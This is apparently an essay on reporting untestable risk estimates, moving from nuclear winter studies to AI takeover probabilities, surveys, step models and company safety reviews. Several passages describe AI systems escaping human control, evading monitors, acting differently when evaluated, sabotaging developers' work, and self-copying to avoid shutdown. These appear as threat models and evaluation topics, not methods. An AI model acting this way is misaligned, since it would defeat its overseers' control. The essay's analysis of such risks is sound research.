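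Keith Browning and colleagues at the UK Meteorological Office made a more cautious forecast, which proved more accurate. They correctly expected most of the smoke to stay in the lowest few kilometers and predicted no unusual change in the Asian monsoon. They had an advantage, because they published in *Nature* in May 1991, four months after Sagan's warning, when satellites had already shown how the plume behaved. Sagan's warning would have been useful if governments could have acted on it in those months, but its failure also gave critics a lasting argument against nuclear winter, even though the fires had barely tested that theory.

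### What different reviewers can catch

A closed meeting like the one in April 1983 lets specialists object before anyone has defended the result in public. But the organizers choose the guests, and outsiders can't see what they said.

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it often misses | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal referees | Gaps in the argument, conclusions that go beyond the results | Mistakes visible only in the data or code | Weeks or months |
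| Rerunning the code | Programming errors, hidden choices, results that depend on one setting | Wrong assumptions that the code carries out correctly | Weeks, if the code is public |
| Model intercomparison | Differences between models given the same inputs | Errors that all the models share | Usually years |
| National academies | Weak links between fields, overconfident summaries of the literature | Mistakes inside individual papers | About 4 years for the 2025 US report on nuclear war |
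| International panels | The same, plus effects and viewpoints that one country might neglect | The same, plus disagreements that members smooth over | About 3 years for the current UN panel |

The disputes described earlier mostly fit this pattern. Referees accepted the paper on the origin of COVID-19, but a reader who worked through its code found errors, and correcting them cut its Bayes factor from 60 to about 4. But rerunning code can't show whether a city would burn as a modeler assumes, which is a question for fire specialists.

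Model intercomparison requires teams to agree on their inputs and on which results to report. Scouras and colleagues found that many Cold War studies began with different amounts of smoke at different heights and did not report the same quantities. This made it hard to tell why two studies' temperatures differed.

Committees depend on the work that reaches them, and they may mistake papers that share the same soot assumptions for independent evidence. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the US committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. This protects a committee from accusations of bias, but officials must then judge the disputed step themselves.

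A critic with access to the code can check an alarming result in weeks, before any announcement. An academy panel needs three or four years, and few authors could justify keeping a serious warning secret that long. Authors can therefore publish the result and the full method on the same day, after the quick check, and an academy can review the wider literature later.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

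The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel has 21 members, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Governments nominated some of them and others came through a public call, but all serve in a personal capacity. (The UN's disarmament chief spoke of 20 members in April 2026.)

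The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, says in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) that one of its groups studies physical effects such as fire and climate, a second studies harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and a third studies the economic and social consequences. The panel must say where scientists agree and where they need more research. It can also commission studies, so it could pay for a missing calculation instead of only noting the gap. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) indicates that the assessment was still under way in November.

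The panel's sponsors have already said what they think the science implies. In the resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, said that the panel's goal was not to be alarmist, but also said of nuclear war that "we must explain why it cannot be won". Nakamitsu heads the UN's disarmament work and is not on the panel, but a panel member who concluded that the climate effects would probably be small would disappoint the people who set it up.

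Some governments have the opposite interest. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favor. The panel could reassure both sides by publishing its reviewers' objections with its answers and by letting members record dissent. If members disagree about soot, explaining the disagreement would be more useful than hiding it in a unanimous report.

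### Interests on every side

Ross, a historian writing for the Arms Control Association, says that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally find severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons emphasize uncertainty or find little cooling. The laboratories benefit from spending on weapons, and Ross says they don't collaborate with civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. He also objects to a Los Alamos scientist's call to be "very even handed". Preferring an estimate because it is moderate, regardless of the evidence, is also a bias.

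But the pattern has important exceptions, so knowing a scientist's employer is a poor substitute for checking the calculation. In 1983, Livermore's internal report broadly agreed with TTAPS, and even Teller, who founded the laboratory and wanted to weaken the theory, wrote that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter. In 2020, Livermore researchers found a larger climate effect than Los Alamos had, though it didn't last as long as the civilian scientists had estimated.

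Campaigners and funders have interests too. According to Scouras and colleagues, US government agencies paid for much of the research in the 1980s. Later sponsors included a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the agency that runs the US weapons laboratories. Several papers from this period end by calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Sponsors can usually influence a field without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to fund. If disarmament groups pay for studies of famine and weapons agencies pay for studies of fires that fail to spread, the literature could be lopsided even if every paper is honest.

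Disclosure helps readers only if it points them to something they can check. A declaration that a weapons agency funded a study is more useful if the researchers also identify which assumptions most reduce the estimated cooling. Scientists who campaign on the issue could likewise identify which assumptions most increase it.

### Working with an opponent

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together, so that neither side can easily dismiss the result. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with the 22 people mentioned earlier who disagreed about AI, and reported it in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists.

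Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They also chose *cruxes*, questions whose answers could change people's minds. One of the best was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

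The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. With only 11 people in each group, one or two people changing their minds could have moved the medians that much. The institute found little sign that participants had misunderstood each other or disagreed much about the next few years. They mainly disagreed about later decades, and to some extent about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

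The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and severity. A survey limited to extinction by 2100 would have made the groups look further apart than they were.

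The method might achieve more on nuclear winter, because opponents can name a simulation that bears directly on their dispute. The Los Alamos team and its critics could agree to run the fire model on Hamburg's wartime firestorm, with each side writing down beforehand how high the simulated smoke would have to rise to change its estimate. The AI participants had no comparable experiment and had to wait for events.

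### Plans and checklists without an outcome

Writing down such commitments in advance is a form of *registration*. Medical researchers file a dated plan in a public archive before a trial, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Researchers estimating an untestable quantity have no trial to run, but they can still register their inputs, the alternatives they will try and the rule for choosing among them, because they don't know the result of a calculation until they run it.

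A registered plan would have helped with the Atlantic estimate, where subtracting global warming once instead of twice delays the tipping date by almost 60 years. Readers would know whether the Ditlevsens had chosen between the two methods before seeing either date. Organizers of expert surveys could also register the wording of their questions and whether they will report a median or an average.

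Registration works less well when researchers already know roughly what result each assumption will produce. Nuclear winter modelers have simulated 5 million tonnes of soot many times, so a team that registers that amount has a good idea of what it will find. Anyone who registered a list of evidence on the origin of COVID-19 today would already know which explanation each item favored. A registered assumption can also be wrong. Some journals go further than registration by reviewing the plan itself and promising to publish the study whatever the result. Referees then can't favor a paper because its answer is dramatic or comforting. Researchers could similarly decide before the final run how they will publicize the result, and keep to that plan even if the danger turns out to be small.

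Reviewers can use a checklist to assess how an estimate is reported even when there is no outcome to compare it with. In 2016, WHO and a group of health researchers published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER) for figures such as the number of women who die in childbirth in countries that don't record every death. Many of those figures can't be verified directly either. The 18 items require authors to name their funders, share their input data, describe every step of the analysis and say how others can get the code. Authors must also explain how they chose their final model, which sources of uncertainty they left out, and why an updated estimate differs from the last one.

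Most of these items would suit a climate or soot model without changes. Mills and colleagues, for instance, would have had to state next to their results that their three runs left out uncertainty about the smoke. An estimate based on expert opinion would need extra items, such as who declined to answer, who dropped out and what the experts read beforehand.

A checklist can't make a weak estimate strong, and authors can complete one carelessly. Disclosures can also be overlooked, as the Ditlevsens' penalty was for years in a supplement. An editor would need to insist that authors start with the assumptions that most affect the answer. For TTAPS, those would have included the fuel in the 100-megaton war. Reason pointed out that the study assumed twice as much flammable material per unit of area there as in the main scenario, perhaps because every bomb fell on a city. Readers of *Parade* learned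 that a small war could cause nuclear winter, but not that the result depended on this assumption.

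## How are AI risk estimates published now, and what would stricter norms change?

Estimates of AI risk reach the public through speeches, surveys, models and company reports. A checklist like GATHER would require anyone publishing an estimate to define the catastrophe, give a time span, say how they expect governments and companies to respond, and show where the number came from. Some current estimates already do part of this, including a few spoken ones.

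### Estimates in speeches and interviews

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone survived. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real chance was lower because governments might slow development.

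A week later he gave a figure for a shorter period. When Patel (2026) asked him in *Paul Christiano* for the risk of a takeover, he answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought that if developers went ahead at full speed, the risk would be significantly above 10% and the chance of superintelligence within a year would be about one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing more than 10% by 33% implies that one built at full speed would have more than a 30% chance of taking over within that year.

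Christiano therefore gave a definition, two time spans and an assumption about policy, which is more than many written estimates contain. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributed his change of mind to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. But nobody can recalculate an estimate such as a coin flip, and like Sagan he announced the estimate together with a proposal, in his case that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

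Journalists dropped some of this detail. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept the condition in its full headline, which adds "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps". But Wells's subtitle was that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had made a weaker claim, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die. Someone with a 30% chance of dying from AI, 25% from heart disease and less from anything else will probably not die from AI, even though it is the most likely cause.

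Several researchers at AI companies have also given figures of about 10%, but the figures are for different events, so they don't show that the researchers agree. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) helped to spread Hubinger's estimate, which was for everyone's death within a decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, but the article's summary gives no date. Christiano's 10% was for a takeover within one year. If that risk stayed the same every year, the chance of a takeover within a decade would be about 65%.

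Hinton has been more open about where such numbers come from. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". That caveat takes a few seconds to say, and a listener who hears it knows not to use the 20% in a calculation.

### What the surveys disclose

The best-documented survey of AI researchers is the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to the group's *FAQ*, the organizers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered $50 for taking part, and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded. The organizers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the question.

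The median was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the third, which named human inability to control AI as the cause. That is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers were. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

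A low response rate matters if non-respondents hold different views. In the most extreme case, where every non-respondent put the risk near zero, the median of all 20,000 people invited would be close to zero, because the half of the 2,778 respondents who gave at least 5% make up only about 7% of those invited. AI Impacts has good evidence against anything so extreme. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried specialists can't have produced the result. This evidence doesn't account for skeptics who refused to take part. When the organizers asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, 2 of the 12 who replied wanted, among other things, to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

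Other critics object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. The three extinction questions contain no such assumption, and their medians were no lower. A more serious weakness, which AI Impacts itself identifies, is that the questions combined extinction with disempowerment. A headline about a 5% "risk of extinction" is therefore wrong, because nobody knows how much of the 5% was for extinction. AI Impacts suspects that the share was low.

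More recent surveys measure different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 1,090 AI experts, about 10% of whom answered, and found that many respondents had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone could hold that policy preference with a P(doom) of 1% or 50%.

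*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted a question from AI Impacts. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. Unlike the AI Impacts respondents, these people had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of typing a number. They also answered after more than two further years of AI progress. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded", which seems to make the question about the risk if nobody slows AI down. Because these four changes happened together, we can't tell from the survey which one mattered most.

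The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) avoids part of this problem by asking national security experts to compare the risk with what they would tolerate. A majority thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept for the sake of world leadership in AI. An expert who sees a 2% risk and would accept 1% gives the same answer as one who sees 30% and would accept 20%, so the result is useful for policy even if the experts disagree about the probability. The institute named its funder, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development.

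### Estimates built from steps

Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, defines an existential risk as one that could destroy all of humanity's future potential. His 2022 report, the model for many later estimates, split the risk by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities (65%).
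2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power and cause great damage (65%).
5. Humanity permanently loses power to them (40%).
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. A skeptic can change only the step she disputes. If she thinks humanity would lose power in 4% of such cases instead of 40%, her total is 0.5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The abstract gave the new total without new values for the steps, so its readers could not tell why he had become more worried.

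Splitting an estimate into steps can also mislead its author. titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver most likely went wrong in how he treated the links between stages. A candidate who survives the first three has shown strengths that should raise his chances in the next three. With a 50% chance at each of the first three stages and 80% at each of the last three, the total would have been 6.4% instead of 1.6%. Similarly, an AI system that had already evaded its developers would have shown abilities that make further harm more likely.

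Other models estimate only one part of the risk. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would be able to automate programming. One version extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 5 months, any number of doublings will take less than 50 months in total. This is true whether AI starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks, so the data on current ability hardly affect the result. The Ditlevsens' equation for the Atlantic had a similar flaw, because it guaranteed a tipping point regardless of the temperature data.

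titotal could find this problem because the forecasters had published their code. They acknowledged some errors, and at the end of 2025 they released a new model that put the automation of programming a few years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Their stated uncertainty is also much wider than the title *AI 2027* suggests. In January 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a range for superintelligence that ran from 2027 to 2195, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

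AI misuse is easier to model from data than loss of control, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and AI systems simulating experts estimated how scores on hacking tests translate into these quantities. The attack stages are well documented, but translating the test scores is still a matter of judgment.

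| Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Assumed policy | What readers can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's lecture and interview | AI takeover | 1 and 3 years | Higher risk at full speed, lower if people slow AI down | His spoken reasons |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years in one wording, none in the others | Left to each respondent | Questions, response rate and effects of wording |
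| Carlsmith's 2022 report | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | By 2070 | Part of the judgment behind each step | Six probabilities and the reasons for them |
| *AI 2027* timeline model | Automation of programming | The date is the result | Not a forecast of catastrophe | Inputs and code |

Funding should be disclosed in the same way. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021). AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the insurer Manulife and the telecommunications company TELUS among the sponsors of the lectures where Christiano spoke. Neither fact shows that an estimate is wrong. Cremer and Kemp are more concerned with definitions. Under one influential definition of existential risk, a future in which people live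 sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology counts as a catastrophe. An estimate that uses this definition could be high even if its author expects nobody to die.

### What companies publish and who may check it

AI companies mostly publish arguments about specific models instead of an overall probability of catastrophe. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work in ways that contribute to a later disaster. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The report did include the argument for this judgment, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed it.

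OpenAI has since adopted *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case lets critics attack one claim at a time. But because its writers set out to support a conclusion, it also needs a reviewer who tries to show that the conclusion is wrong.

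Outside reviewers now have much better access, but AI companies keep some control over what the reviewers publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

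In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even a narrow redaction could hide how often a model fails. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model escaped its monitor in 40 of 500 trials, and the company removes the number 40 because it would help attackers. Readers can't tell whether the failure rate was 8% or 0.2%. Stricter norms would let the evaluator say whether any redaction hides a fact that would change a reader's conclusion, and would limit how long a company could delay a report. Evaluators should also publish the agreed scope, because readers may otherwise assume that the evaluators checked everything outside it and found no problems.

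These arrangements are still better than those at Los Alamos, where outside scientists can't run the fire model at all. But an examiner with a desk at the company depends on the company for continued access, and may hesitate to publish something that would end it.

### One invented estimate, written twice

Suppose some analysts estimate the chance that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions will kill at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2045. They use three steps, each conditional on the one before. Companies build AI that outperforms experts at nearly all computer-based work (80%), at least one such system escapes human control (40%), and it causes the deaths (20%). Multiplying the three gives 6.4%. A newspaper might publish the result like this:

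> Researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6.4%.

The analysts are unsure about every input, so they also choose a low and a high value for each. The last column of the next table shows the total when one step varies and the other two stay at their central values.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Total when only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 50% | 80% | 95% | 4% to 7.6% |
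| Escape | 10% | 40% | 70% | 1.6% to 11.2% |
| Deaths | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.6% to 16% |
| All three multiplied | 0.1% | 6.4% | 33% | |

The deaths step has the most influence because its range is the widest in proportion. Its high value is 25 times its low value, compared with 7 times for escape and about 2 for building. With this table, the analysts can write a full report:

> Our central estimate is a 6% chance that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions will kill at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2045. Inputs we consider plausible give anything from 0.1% to 33%. We assume that laws and company safety practices stay as they were in December 2026. The estimate multiplies three judged probabilities, none of them a measured frequency. The most influential is the chance that an AI system beyond human control would kill this many people. Varying it alone moves the total from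 0.6% to 16%. We see a 30% chance that our three steps misdescribe the danger, for example because less capable AI could also cause such a catastrophe. In that case the risk might be between 1% and 20%, and allowing for this would put our overall estimate between about 5% and 10%. If independent testers spend a year trying to make the leading systems evade monitoring and none succeeds, we will halve our probability that a system escapes human control, and the total will fall to 3%. If AI agents in a realistic exercise disable a simulated national power grid and keep engineers from restoring it, we will double our probability that an escaped system would kill this many people, and the total will rise to 13%. All three of us work on AI safety, and a foundation that funds AI safety research paid for this study. Our spreadsheet is public.

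The longer version also shows that the analysts chose to get the 6% by multiplying the central values, which is not the same as giving their overall probability. If they gave a 25% weight to the low set of inputs, 50% to the central set and 25% to the high set, the average would be about 12%. A careful reader could ask why the headline isn't 12%, and the analysts would have to answer. The newspaper's sentence leaves out the information a reader would need to ask that question.

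The range runs from 0.1%, with all three inputs at their lowest, to 33%, with all three at their highest. If the errors in the three steps were unrelated, a rough calculation that combines them on a logarithmic scale would narrow the range to between 0.4% and 19%. The wider range is safer, though, because an analyst who is too pessimistic about whether AI would escape is probably also too pessimistic about what it would do next.

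### Would full reports slow warnings down?

Christiano saw a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months, and a warning that arrived after a three-year review would be useless to anyone who agreed with him. Warnings without detailed estimates also seem to work. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Few people would have shared a table of conditional probabilities, but Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that his post had 24.1 million views by the next day or so. Within a week, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, several chief executives of AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown.

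But the resignation may not have caused the change. Two months earlier, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, had asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. It gave no probability and didn't need one to argue that AI progress might outrun people's ability to control it. Stricter norms would apply only to published figures, so they wouldn't affect warnings like this one.

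For those who do, the delay can be short. Christiano defined a takeover in the sentence after his warning. The invented report is only a few paragraphs long, and analysts who have already made the estimate could write it in a day. If the risk is 10% a year, a week's delay would expose people to a risk of about 0.2%, only some of which would be avoidable. Waiting three years for a national academy to review the estimate would expose them to a risk of about 27%, which is a strong reason to publish before that review.

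### Would they make guesses look like science?

The opposite objection is that full reporting makes guesses more persuasive than they deserve to be. Cosmos Institute argues that people already treat P(doom) as casual shorthand one moment and as a serious input to policy the next. Its example is an investment strategist who told CNBC that AI had a 50/50 chance of destroying humanity by mid-century, which many viewers would take for a measurement. Three guesses in a table, with a sensitivity analysis and a public spreadsheet, could look even more like a measurement than one guess.

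Careful wording only partly prevents the danger that an estimate will be quoted without its uncertainty. The analysts can say that no input is a measured frequency and give the range of 0.1% to 33% in the second sentence, but a journalist can still quote the 6% alone. The analysts could also leave out the total and publish only the estimate for each step. Readers would lose a convenient number, but they could still see which estimate the analysts were least sure about and what evidence would change it.

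That version would come close to the Cosmos Institute's recommendation that researchers publish claims that can be proved wrong. The institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a precise probability of the next one. Institutions can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and wait for observable milestones before doing more. A promise to halve the probability of the escape step after a year of failed attacks is such a milestone. Anybody can check next year whether the analysts kept that promise, although their estimate for 2045 can't be proved wrong for many years.

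Cremer and Kemp raise the related worry that alarming claims about extinction can help justify exceptional and dangerous measures. A full report doesn't remove that danger, but it gives opponents specific claims to challenge. If a government cited the 6% to justify emergency powers, opponents could ask which of the three steps those powers would make less likely, and by how much.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

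People should report AI risk differently from nuclear winter, partly because researchers can test much of the building step directly, by giving new AI systems difficult tasks every few months. Christiano updated an estimate in this way after the mathematical results. Tests of behavior are less conclusive, because a model that behaves well during an evaluation may act differently when conditions change. No safe test can show whether an escaped system would kill a tenth of humanity.

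The other difference is that AI risk depends heavily on how people respond to the forecast. A forecast about AI can change how the technology develops, whereas a prediction of how far 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth might make a war less likely but doesn't change the physics. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% if nobody regulates it and 4% if governments do, and suppose governments will act only on a forecast of at least 10%. Any published forecast of 10% or more then leads to regulation that lowers the risk to 4%, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 20%, so no single number will be right once it is published.

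She can avoid this by publishing both figures, 20% without regulation and 4% with it. Climate scientists similarly give separate projections for different levels of emissions. Christiano came close to doing this when he put the risk at about 50% if development went ahead at full speed and hoped it would be lower if governments intervened, but an official would also need a number for the lower risk. As with the mask mandates discussed earlier, the difference between the two figures has to reflect the effect of regulation itself, not the dangers that prompted it.

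After a successful warning, people may think that the forecaster exaggerated. If governments regulate and no catastrophe happens by 2045, critics will quote her 20% estimate. If she had recorded estimates both with and without regulation, readers could see that she gave a 96% chance of no catastrophe with regulation. The 20% would still be unchecked, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the law.

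A forecast can also increase the danger. A government that reads about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year might try to build it before its rivals do. It might also distrust the people giving the warning. TechRadar reports that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Explaining the assumptions in writing would not remove that suspicion, but it would let Chinese researchers redo the estimate with their own numbers and publish where they disagree.
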